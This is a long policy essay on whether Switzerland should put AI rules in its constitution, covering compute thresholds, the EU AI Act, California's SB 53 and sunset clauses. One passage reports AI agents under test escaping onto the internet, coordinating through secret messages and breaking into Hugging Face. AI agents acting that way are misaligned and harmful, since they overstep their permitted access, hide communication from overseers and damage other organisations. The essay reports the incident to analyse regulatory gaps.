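On 12 February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt existing laws where the convention requires it, rather than propose a general AI act like the European Union's. Most changes are meant to apply to particular sectors, such as health or transport, with general rules only where fundamental rights are at stake, for example in data protection. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025.

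The Council of Europe is the organisation of 46 states behind the European Convention on Human Rights. Its AI convention covers AI systems used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. Each state must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how. States must ensure that AI systems are assessed for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people can complain if a system has seriously affected their rights. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses, though the convention itself bans none. Activities that protect national security are exempt.

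Parts of the convention resemble the first paragraph of the Internet Initiative in that both set an aim and leave the means to national legislation. But their legal effects in Switzerland could differ. Swiss courts must apply treaties, so people could use a ratified convention to argue against a federal act, which they could not do with a new constitutional article. The argument might be weak, since many of the convention's duties are too general for a judge to decide a case on them.

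The government gave its departments until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft law for consultation. Consultations last at least three months, and the government must then revise the draft before sending it to parliament. If parliament passes the law, opponents can demand a referendum. New AI provisions are therefore unlikely to take effect before 2028. The Internet Initiative would probably take longer. Voters may not decide on it until 2032, and if they approve it, it would still need an implementing act.

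Changes have come faster through ordinances, the lowest level of federal law. The government amended one to create a network of federal offices that deal with AI, with effect from 1 February 2026. According to the amendment published by the Bundesrat, the members include the offices responsible for justice, communications and cybersecurity. A unit of the Federal Chancellery coordinates the network and runs a contact point. The amendment is an organisational measure and imposes no duties on AI companies. However, neither parliament nor voters had to approve it, and the government can reorganise the network at any time.

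Business groups think Switzerland already has most of the rules it needs for AI. economiesuisse (2026) argues that the country has many technology-neutral rules on data protection, information security and telecommunications, along with laws for particular sectors. A technology-neutral rule applies whatever tool someone uses. A company that leaks medical records breaks data protection law whether an employee or a chatbot leaked them, and the law doesn't need updating when chatbots improve. The argument is weaker for dangers that earlier lawmakers never had to consider. For example, no Swiss statute specifically requires a developer to test a general-purpose AI model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

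Swiss companies also have to follow European rules if they want European customers. In an analysis citing the think tank Bruegel, BAKOM counts 59 digital measures that the European Commission has proposed since 2020, of which 44 have been completed. A Zurich start-up that sells recruitment software in Germany must comply with the EU's AI Act whatever the Swiss constitution contains. This limits what a Swiss article could achieve, but it also reduces the cost of a Swiss rule that matches the European one.

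### Parliament's own digital article

By March 2026 both chambers of parliament had backed a demand for a constitutional article on digitalisation, and the government was already working on one, according to Netzwoche's *Auch Nationalrat gibt grünes Licht für Digitalisierungsartikel in der Verfassung* (2026). The industry association digitalswitzerland (2025) and three partner organisations had supported two proposals for stronger coordination of digital policy, one through targeted changes to laws and the other through the constitution. They hope this will speed up the country's digital transformation.

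The reason is mostly federalism. Switzerland's 26 cantons run many of the services people want to use online, and the federal government can't make them adopt common systems without a constitutional basis. If parliament passes the article, it will go to a mandatory referendum. Depending on its wording, the article could later help the federal government set common rules for the AI systems that cantonal offices use. For example, a rule that tax offices in every canton must let people appeal an automated assessment to a human might need a constitutional basis.

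### Digital integrity in the cantons

Some cantons have added digital rights to their constitutions. On 18 June 2023, 94% of voters in Geneva approved a right to digital integrity. The article protects people against abusive processing of data about their digital lives. It also includes a right to security online, a right to be forgotten and a right to a life offline. The canton may have personal data processed abroad only if the data are adequately protected there. Neuchâtel followed on 24 November 2024, with almost 92% in favour.

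In January 2023, about forty members of Vaud's cantonal parliament proposed a similar article, and in March 2024 the Pirate Party began collecting signatures for one in the canton of Zug. The party's initiative in Zurich was more specific about AI, because its proposed right to digital integrity included a right not to be judged by a machine.

The large majorities in Geneva and Neuchâtel are weak evidence of support for AI regulation. Hardly anyone opposes integrity, and neither article asked voters to accept an obvious drawback. A better test would be a proposal to stop a canton from using a particular AI system, with an estimate of how much more the canton would have to spend on staff.

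The articles can have only a small effect on private AI companies, because federal law takes precedence over cantonal law and already regulates how companies handle personal data. The rights are mainly useful against cantonal and communal authorities. A pensioner in Geneva could invoke the right to a life offline if an office accepted applications only through a website, although a court would have to decide how much offline service the canton must provide.

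A cantonal right can bind those authorities more strongly than a federal right would bind parliament. Geneva's constitutional court could annul a cantonal law that violated digital integrity, but judges could not annul a federal act on such grounds.

### Examples from other countries

The best-known foreign article is in Chile's constitution, which was amended in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. Lawmakers must regulate the use of such technology on people and protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The article doesn't mention AI, but AI software makes much of this information useful, because raw brain signals are hard to interpret.

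Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, tested it himself. He bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records electrical activity in the brain, and complained that the company kept his data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour. It ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The court relied partly on the new constitutional text, so a broadly worded right had an effect within two years. However, one case brought by a politician is limited evidence, and existing privacy and consent rules might have produced the same result.

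In Mexico, legislators have proposed adding AI to the list of subjects on which the federal congress may legislate. Like Switzerland, Mexico is a federal state, and a clear national power would help it avoid different AI laws in each of its 32 states. The amendment would not itself set any rules for AI.

A New Hampshire proposal would instead limit the state's power to regulate computing. It would add a right to compute to the state constitution, protecting people's freedom to own and use computing technology. Montana created a similar right in an ordinary law in 2025. That law lets the state restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If New Hampshire put such a test in its constitution, a company could ask a court to strike down a state AI safety law, and the legislature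 could not remove the test by amending a statute. Federal AI laws would still apply, because a state constitution cannot override them.

An Austrian petition, *KI-Grundrechte einführen*, calls for fundamental rights concerning AI in constitutional or ordinary federal law. These would protect society from AI's harmful effects and gradually grant AI systems freedoms according to how useful the systems are. In Austria, even a petition with 100,000 signatures only obliges parliament to debate it.

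### Competence articles, rights and prohibitions

The table sorts these proposals and articles by the main kind of rule they contain.

| Proposal or article | Kind of rule | Whom it mainly binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Internet Initiative | Competence article, with a list of duties for companies | Parliament, then online and AI providers | Signatures due by 3 September 2027 |
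| Swiss digital security initiative | Competence article | Federal government | Signatures due by 2 December 2027 |
| Swiss digitalisation article | Competence article | Federal government and probably cantons | Government working on a draft |
| Mexican federal power over AI | Competence article | Federal congress | Proposed |
| Digital integrity in Geneva and Neuchâtel | Right | Cantonal and communal authorities | In force |
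| Chilean protection of brain activity | Right, with a mandate to legislate | Lawmakers, authorities and companies | In force since 2021 |
| New Hampshire right to compute | Right that limits regulation | State legislature | Proposed |
| Austrian petition on AI | Rights | Lawmakers | Petition |
| Swiss e-ID initiative | Specific prohibitions and a right | Authorities and businesses | Signatures due by 17 May 2028 |

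Competence articles are the most common of the Swiss federal proposals. They contain few details, so they are unlikely to be too rigid, but they also guarantee little because parliament decides how strict the resulting law will be.

Rights give judges more influence, so the value of a right depends on what judges are allowed to do. Girardi could use Chile's new right against a company almost immediately, but a similar right in the Swiss federal constitution would not help against a federal act. How much a right protects people also depends on its content. The right to compute would use the same legal technique as digital integrity, but to make AI harder to regulate.

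The only specific prohibitions among these proposals concern the Swiss state's digital wallets. None of the proposals bans a type of AI model, requires safety tests before a model's release or sets a compute threshold (a number of training operations above which legal rules apply to a model). Anyone drafting such a rule for a constitution would have no precedent to follow.

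## How quickly do AI rules go out of date?

The European Union and California already have compute thresholds in ordinary laws. Developers have since found ways to build leading AI models with less compute than California's threshold, and EU legislators have had to rewrite definitions and postpone deadlines. Duties to report accidents, keep a person responsible for decisions and admit inspectors have lasted longer, though that may be only because they demand so little.

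### Two thresholds

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes data. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

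This model would be above the EU's threshold and below California's. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Developers must publish a report on each new model above that threshold. If they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. President Biden's executive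 order of October 2023 used the same threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Lawmakers had good practical reasons to choose training compute. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone tests it. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups. Models trained with more compute had also generally been more capable. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request before SB 53 passed, advised lawmakers to keep thresholds adaptable and be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

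### What California's threshold missed

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms but still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The totals include the later stages of training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts those stages, so the models are still below its threshold.

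Suppose a company trains one of the best models on the market with 5 × 10^25 operations. If it has never trained a larger one, it is not a "frontier developer" under SB 53 and has none of the law's duties. If it has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the law applies to it, but the company doesn't have to publish a report on the smaller model or cover that model in its safety framework.

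A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that Anthropic's largest models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer. Anthropic publishes safety reports voluntarily, so the public probably loses little information about it. The gap matters more for a company that publishes only what the law requires.

The California Legislature foresaw part of the problem when it warned, in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. It did not mention that models at the frontier might fall below the threshold within a year.

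The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the model in the example, at 5 × 10^25, but it might not cover equally capable models for long. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in just over two years, and about 4 × 10^23 in five. Cheaper chips would also bring more ordinary models above 10^25. A rule that kept the same threshold could then miss dangerous models while burdening harmless ones.

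Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when someone uses it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which can make them much better at mathematics and programming without any extra training.

Other measures also have gaps. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss a large increase in ability.

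In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three other measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These were meant to inform the public, not drafted as legal thresholds. Still, a committee that wanted to replace training compute would have had four new candidates in a single autumn and no experience of enforcing any of them.

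### Who can correct the number?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by legislators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

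The Commission can also classify a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is exceptional and does not pose such a risk. The Commission can therefore correct individual mistakes before it changes the threshold.

California's legislators considered a similar power and dropped it. The California State Assembly's analysis of July 2025 describes a draft that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. In the September version, the Department of Technology could only advise the legislature on changes. This is defensible because moving the threshold changes which companies have to obey the law, but it means that correcting the 10^26 threshold takes a new bill. By contrast, a ballot measure proposed in early 2026 left a capability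 threshold to a new commission, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

The EU can change its number nearly as easily as Switzerland can change a figure in an ordinance, while California's number is in the equivalent of a Swiss act. A number in the Swiss constitution would be harder to correct than either.

### A definition from before ChatGPT

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use. It set strict rules for software that ranks job applicants, for example, and hardly any for spam filters. This worked for software built to do one job. But people can use the same general-purpose model to write a birthday poem or reject a job application, and the draft contained no specific duties for the companies that develop such models.

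OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, in November 2022. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the law that December, and the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. Because the law had not yet passed, negotiators could still fill the gap, and in December 2023 they agreed on the present rules for general-purpose models, including the 10^25 threshold.

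A Swiss initiative committee could not have done the same, because an initiative's wording is final before the first signature is collected. If a committee had copied the Commission's draft in April 2021 and taken as long as the fireworks campaign, Swiss voters would have voted in November 2025 on a text with no specific rules for the companies behind general-purpose models.

### Postponed deadlines

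The Commission proposed the first amendments to the finished AI Act in November 2025. Legislators adopted them in 2026 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, three days after publication (Lewis Silkin, 2026). This was just in time, because the main rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August.

These rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the European leasing association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months.

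A postponed deadline is weaker evidence that a rule has gone out of date than a frontier model that falls below the threshold. The bodies writing the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required. The delay was also partly a political concession to the many companies that had lobbied for less regulation. Still, legislators concluded within two years of the Act's entry into force that its deadlines no longer worked.

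The amendments also strengthened parts of the Act. An online guide to the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts eleven changes and says none rolled back rules already in force. The number of banned practices rose from eight to ten. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, gained a larger role in enforcement. Legislators made these changes in a little over eight months, less than half the time a Swiss committee is given just to collect signatures.

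### A benchmark on the Swiss timetable

A rule could also go out of date quickly if campaigners wrote a capability into it to avoid the weaknesses of compute. For example, the benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, so it could no longer distinguish well between the best models.

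Suppose a committee launches an initiative on the day of the 20% score. Its text requires an independent safety test before the release of any AI system that scores above 50% on CORE-Bench. The committee expects this to cover a few exceptional future systems. The table assumes that the initiative takes as long as the fireworks ban and has the same two-year deadline for implementing rules.

| Months after launch | The initiative | CORE-Bench |
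|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signature collection begins | About 20% |
| 15 | Volunteers are still collecting signatures | Saturated |
| 18 | The committee submits its signatures | Saturated for 3 months |
| 55 | Voters decide | Saturated for more than 3 years |
| 79 | Implementing rules are due | Saturated for more than 5 years |

The threshold would have lost its purpose before the committee submitted its signatures. By the time of the vote, it would cover nearly every leading model and probably many cheap ones that nobody considered dangerous. The benchmark's questions and answers might also have ended up in training data, so a high score would no longer prove much. If the procedure took as long as the law allows, the vote would come after 76 months instead of 55.

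CORE-Bench is a convenient example because AI systems mastered it so quickly, and harder tests last longer. But broader measures suggest that progress has accelerated. The best score on an index of many benchmarks, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, has risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. A drafter who estimates a number's useful life from older experience may therefore overestimate it.

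Waiting for the technology to settle down is risky too. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late leaves society exposed to serious risks. That warning concerned ordinary laws such as SB 53, which a legislature can amend in its next session, and it applies more strongly to a constitution, which is harder to amend.

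### What has lasted

The EU AI Act is useful for comparing different kinds of rules because legislators revised all of them at the same time. The table compares the Commission's first draft with the law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Subject | Draft of April 2021 | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | List of techniques in an annex | General features, such as some degree of autonomy |
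| Developers of general-purpose models | No specific duties | Separate chapter, with a 10^25 threshold |
| Banned practices | 4 | 10 |
| Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Providers report within 15 days | Usually within 15 days, sooner in the gravest cases |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Required | Required, but not yet applicable |
| Inspection | Authorities can demand documents and data | Authorities can demand documents and data |

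Legislators changed nearly everything that described the technology, but mostly kept the basic duties of people and companies. The human oversight rule remains in the text, but it is the least tested of these duties because it is one of the high-risk rules that legislators postponed, and it has not yet taken effect.

American states have adopted similar duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. This agreement is less impressive because the states did not decide independently. Ziosi notes that California's SB 53 inspired the other two frameworks. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

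The idea that a person should be responsible for important decisions is much older than modern AI. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing judgments about people's behaviour on automated personality profiles. An EU directive of 1995 gave people a broader right not to be subject to important decisions made only by a computer, and the data protection regulation that replaced it in 2018 kept that right with some exceptions. Switzerland's revised data protection act, in force since September 2023, lets people ask for a human to review many automated decisions. Language models have almost nothing in common with the computers of 1978, but people still need someone to complain to when an automated decision is unfair.

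### Do broad principles last only because they settle little?

SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and risk summaries are so loose that they will rarely need updating. A large developer must publish a safety framework, but the law does not set standards for its contents, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak precautions. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

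The duty to report incidents failed to cover a serious attack in 2026. Between June and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it.

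The problem was how the law defined a reportable incident, and not obviously that the law had gone out of date. Outside evaluations, the law covers a short list of incidents, such as those that cause death or injury. The office says the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. If he is right, California could have had a law with broader reporting rules in 2024, and the gap came from the political compromise that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of that bill.

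A precise rule ages quickly if its details depend on something that changes quickly. The sceptics' case is weaker when they assume that all precise rules age quickly. Switzerland's slaughter ban of 1893 is precise about what people may do to an animal but doesn't depend on a particular machine, and it still applies. The two-franc gambling limit was just as precise, but inflation made it outdated.

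A reporting duty can be specific in the same durable way. For example, a law could require a developer to inform the authorities within 15 days if its AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, including during a test. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, however much compute the models had used. The law would eventually need interpretation, for instance to decide whether the original developer must report what a model does after a customer downloads it and runs it as an agent.

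Vague principles can also gain force over time, but only if courts can apply them. In December 2023 the EU's highest court applied the data protection rule on automated decisions to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. Until then, the rule had left this open, and lenders could say that their own staff made the decision. In Switzerland, however, a federal act could still override a court's reading of a constitutional principle.

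Powers of inspection are the best counterexample to the sceptics' argument. After the attack on Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI let them in. Their inquiry covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked. A legal right to enter the premises, question staff and read internal records would have changed the inquiry, and a law granting that right would not need to define a dangerous model.

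The companies evidently expected such rules to affect them. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. The company also lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen that law. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that OpenAI also wanted to make business harder for its competitors, which would work only if the duties were a burden.

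California has since returned to the requirements it left out of SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws establishing a framework for independent AI safety assessors and a state registry of AI auditors. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and state power to order emergency shutdowns. Both resemble demands in the bill he vetoed in 2024, before most of the models that now worry legislators existed.

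## Can a constitutional AI rule be written so that it can still be updated?

Drafters can put an AI rule in a constitution and still allow its details to change. They can give the rule an end date, let parliament or the government adjust it, or add a fallback that applies if nobody acts. But most clauses that make a rule easier to update also return some control to the politicians it was supposed to bind. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for binding them.

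### The case for tying parliament's hands

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster compared such rules to the rope in Homer's story. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew his judgement would fail once he heard the sirens. Elster called this precommitment, which means removing an option in advance because one expects to choose badly later.

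Suppose voters decide that developers must have powerful AI models independently tested before release. Five years later, a company offers to bring 3,000 jobs to Zurich if parliament exempts its new model. Members who face an election that autumn may find the offer hard to refuse, even if most of them supported the test when no jobs depended on it. If the test is in the constitution, they can answer that parliament has no power to grant the exemption.

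Entrenchment also makes lobbying harder. The benefits of a weaker AI law go to a few companies, while the risks are spread over everyone, so the companies have far more reason to follow a bill line by line than the public does. They can weaken a federal act by winning majorities in two chambers, perhaps on a clause that hardly any voter will read, but to change the constitution they would have to win a public national campaign.

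The best argument for a constitutional rule is that some harm is irreversible. The usual defense of ordinary law, that parliament can learn from its mistakes, is weak if the first mistake lets a developer publish a model that helps people build biological weapons. Thousands of users could copy the model within hours, and no later act could get the copies back.

A rough formula shows what the disagreement depends on. Entrenching a rule is worthwhile if

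q × H > p × C × T

Here q is the amount by which entrenchment lowers the chance that parliament drops a good rule, and H is the harm that would follow if it did. Similarly, p is the chance that the rule is wrong, C is the yearly cost of a wrong rule, and T is the number of years entrenchment adds to correcting it. Suppose a wrong rule costs 500 million francs a year, entrenchment delays its correction by four years, and the chance of error is 50%. The expected cost of rigidity is then 1 billion francs. With a harm of 100 billion francs, entrenchment is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a bad repeal by more than one percentage point. Nobody can measure q or H for advanced AI, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the rule belongs in the constitution.

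### The case against

Elster later withdrew much of this comparison, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitution-makers mostly bind other people, whereas Ulysses bound himself. The roughly 40% of voters who opposed the fireworks ban did not choose to be bound by it, and neither did the children who will be adults when the rule no longer fits.

A constitutional AI rule would also bind parliament less than it seems to, because Swiss courts must apply federal acts even when they contradict the constitution. The rule would still have political force, but it would be weakest when a determined majority in parliament wants to get around it, which is the situation that worries its supporters most.

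The argument from irreversible harm also assumes that voters entrench the right rule. With AI, the chance of error is high because they would have to choose the rule years before the danger is well understood. For example, a requirement to test whether models help with biological weapons would do nothing about a model that breaks out of its developer's computers.

A constitutional rule that is too lax, however, is easier to correct than one that is too strict. Parliament can usually add a stricter act under its existing powers, but it cannot relax the constitutional rule without another national vote or an open breach of the constitution. A sensible drafter would therefore put only a low minimum in the constitution and leave the rest to ordinary law, though a low minimum is less useful if parliament refuses to do more.

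Research on whole constitutions gives some support for flexibility. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tried to identify every constitutional replacement, amendment and suspension in independent states since 1789. In an early paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, they reasoned that the main threat comes from ambitious leaders, often during a crisis. A constitution can survive if it is enforced well enough to stop such leaders or can adapt enough to satisfy them. Their book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, involve more groups and contain more detail.

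Constitutions last an average of 19 years worldwide and 43 years in democracies, according to the three researchers' figures, which Richard Albert, an American constitutional lawyer, cited in an interview with the magazine The Sun. The Swiss constitution of 1874 lasted 125 years and was amended well over a hundred times, which fits the theory. But stable countries may find it easier both to keep a constitution and to amend it calmly. Drafters also cannot use a finding about how constitutions survive to predict whether one AI article will still make sense in ten years.

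### Detailed constitutions as a way to control parliament

*Constitutions Unentrenched* (Versteeg and Zackin, 2016) examined the constitutions of democratic countries and of states within them, and found that most are revised too often to be well suited to protecting principles against future change. Political theorists, by contrast, often assume that a constitution should contain a few broad principles and be hard to change.

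Versteeg and Zackin then looked at the periods in which different regions moved away from highly entrenched constitutions. In each period, the drafters wanted to limit the discretion of the people who interpret and carry out the constitution. They wrote very specific instructions and updated them as circumstances changed.

For example, several American states borrowed heavily for canals and railways and defaulted in the early 1840s. Voters no longer trusted legislators to work out what responsible borrowing meant, so New York's constitution of 1846 required voter approval for most large new debts.

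The best answer to the complaint that detail does not belong in a constitution is that campaigners write a long AI article to supervise a parliament they think has let them down. This only works if voters can revise the article quickly. A Swiss initiative takes four to six years from the first signature to the vote, which may be tolerable for rules on public debt but is far too slow for rules that rely on an AI benchmark.

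### Do strict amendment rules prevent amendments?

The drawbacks of putting an AI rule in the constitution depend partly on how hard the constitution is to amend. Researchers disagree about whether the formal amendment rules are a good measure of that difficulty.

Switzerland has amended its constitution about 1.5 times a year since 2000. Yet one ranking, cited in Albert's *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, puts it in the group of countries whose constitutions are hardest to amend, alongside the United States, Japan and Australia. The United States last completed an amendment in 1992, and Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution.

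Ginsburg and Melton attribute such differences to culture. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they find that a country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. They measure this culture by how often the country amended its previous constitution.

The measure fits Switzerland, which amended its old constitution about 1.1 times a year. But the old constitution also had the double majority and the popular initiative, so that rate reflects the rules as well as people's attitudes. The same problem affects the American case. Albert notes that the United States has a fossilised amendment culture on this measure, because it never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the consent of all 13 states,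 which may be enough to explain why it never happened.

In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2022) blames the sceptical findings on badly chosen variables and unsuitable methods. He built an index of constitutional rigidity for 94 democracies by analysing their veto players, the people or bodies that can block a change. An amendment proposed by the Swiss parliament needs the approval of four: the National Council, the Council of States, the voters and the cantons. An initiative needs only the voters and the cantons. Judging Switzerland by parliament's procedure alone would therefore make its constitution look more rigid than it is.

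In *Changing the Rules*, which covers more than 100 democracies, Tsebelis argues that strict amendment rules are necessary, but not sufficient, for amendments to be rare and minor. A country with strict rules can still amend its constitution often if enough people want it to, as Switzerland does. A country with loose rules and hardly any amendments would be evidence against his claim.

That claim is compatible with culture mattering a lot, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The main difficulty for someone drafting a constitutional article on AI is that both papers count amendments on every subject. A country that amends its constitution often may still leave one obscure number uncorrected, as the Swiss limit on embryos showed.

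### One rule, four drafts

Suppose Swiss campaigners want developers to have dangerous AI models tested by an independent body before release in Switzerland. They could write this as a competence article, a duty with a stated purpose, a numerical limit or a ban with a sunset clause:

- **Competence article:** "The Confederation shall legislate on safety tests for AI models that could seriously endanger the public."
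- **Duty with a purpose:** "To protect the public from mass casualties, anyone releasing an AI model that could contribute substantially to them must first have it tested independently."
- **Numerical limit:** "Nobody may release an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations without an independent safety test."
- **Ban with a sunset clause:** "Nobody may release a new general-purpose AI model without an independent safety test. This article expires seven years after its adoption."

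The table shows how each draft would work in three scenarios. In the first, better algorithms make models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as dangerous as larger ones. In the second, Switzerland joins a treaty that requires its members to admit every model whose developer has passed an international audit, even if nobody has tested the model itself. In the third, parliament passes no implementing act.

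| Draft | Compute stops tracking risk | A treaty requires audits instead of tests | Parliament is unwilling to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence article | Parliament or the government adjusts the rules | Parliament changes the act | No tests take place |
| Duty with a purpose | No number to correct, but the authorities must judge which models are dangerous | Conflict, though parliament can argue that audits serve the same purpose | Developers have a duty, but nobody approves testers or punishes breaches |
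| Numerical limit | Misses dangerous models unless parliament adds a stricter act | Conflict for every model above the limit | Officials know which models need a test, but have no testers or penalties |
| Ban with a sunset clause | Still covers all general-purpose models, but not specialised ones | Conflict until the article expires | Same gaps, and parliament can wait for the end date |

The competence article handles the first two events best but is useless in the third. It is flexible because it gives parliament discretion, which the campaigners distrust. The Internet Initiative, which combines a competence article with a list of duties for companies, has the same weakness.

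The duty defined by its purpose is a reasonable compromise. It specifies the harm, so it would still make sense if developers changed how they train models, and parliament could not easily claim that a complaints form fulfils it. But "contribute substantially" is vague. A developer would say that its model only repeats what is in textbooks, and without an implementing act, no official would be responsible for challenging that claim.

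The ban is broad enough to avoid the main weakness of a threshold, but it looks crude because it would require a test even for a harmless chatbot that helps children with spelling. Its end date limits the harm. The ban would still not cover a model that only designs viruses.

The treaty is a problem for all three drafts that contain a substantive rule. Swiss courts would probably apply the treaty, and the article would remain in the constitution even though the authorities no longer followed it. Campaigners can reduce this risk by describing the result they want and leaving the method open. For example, "independent assessment" would allow an audit, while "safety test" arguably would not.

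### Sunset, delegation and default clauses

Some constitutions make most provisions fairly easy to change and give a few extra protection. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, describe this as a common third model between short, rigid constitutions and long, flexible ones. The Swiss constitution has only one amendment procedure for all its articles, but drafters can get some of the same effect by writing a special rule into an article.

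A **sunset clause** makes a rule expire after a set time unless its supporters organise a vote to keep it, so critics don't have to organise a national vote to remove a rule that has become outdated. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and every law should expire after that time.

Switzerland already sets end dates for its most important taxes, as well as for moratoria. The federal government may levy value-added tax and direct federal tax only until the end of 2035. Voters have renewed these powers twice this century, in 2004 and 2018. A rule with an end date can therefore continue if people still want it, but each renewal requires a national vote.

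The length of the period is difficult to choose. Campaigners who wanted to renew a seven-year ban by initiative would have to start before they could see how it worked. At the pace of the fireworks campaign, they would need to begin collecting signatures 29 months after the first vote, or after eight months if the authorities used all the time the law allows. Parliament could renew the ban much faster, but only if it were willing.

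A **delegation clause** lets parliament or the government change part of the rule. The article on value-added tax is a useful model because voters decided in advance how far parliament could raise the standard rate and for what reason. The article sets maximum rates but lets parliament raise the standard rate by up to one percentage point, through an ordinary act, if an ageing population makes pensions hard to finance.

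A narrow range would not work for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, even a government allowed to lower the threshold a hundredfold would reach that limit in a little more than four years. The drafter would have to let the government replace the measure, and then only the stated purpose would limit its choice of a new one.

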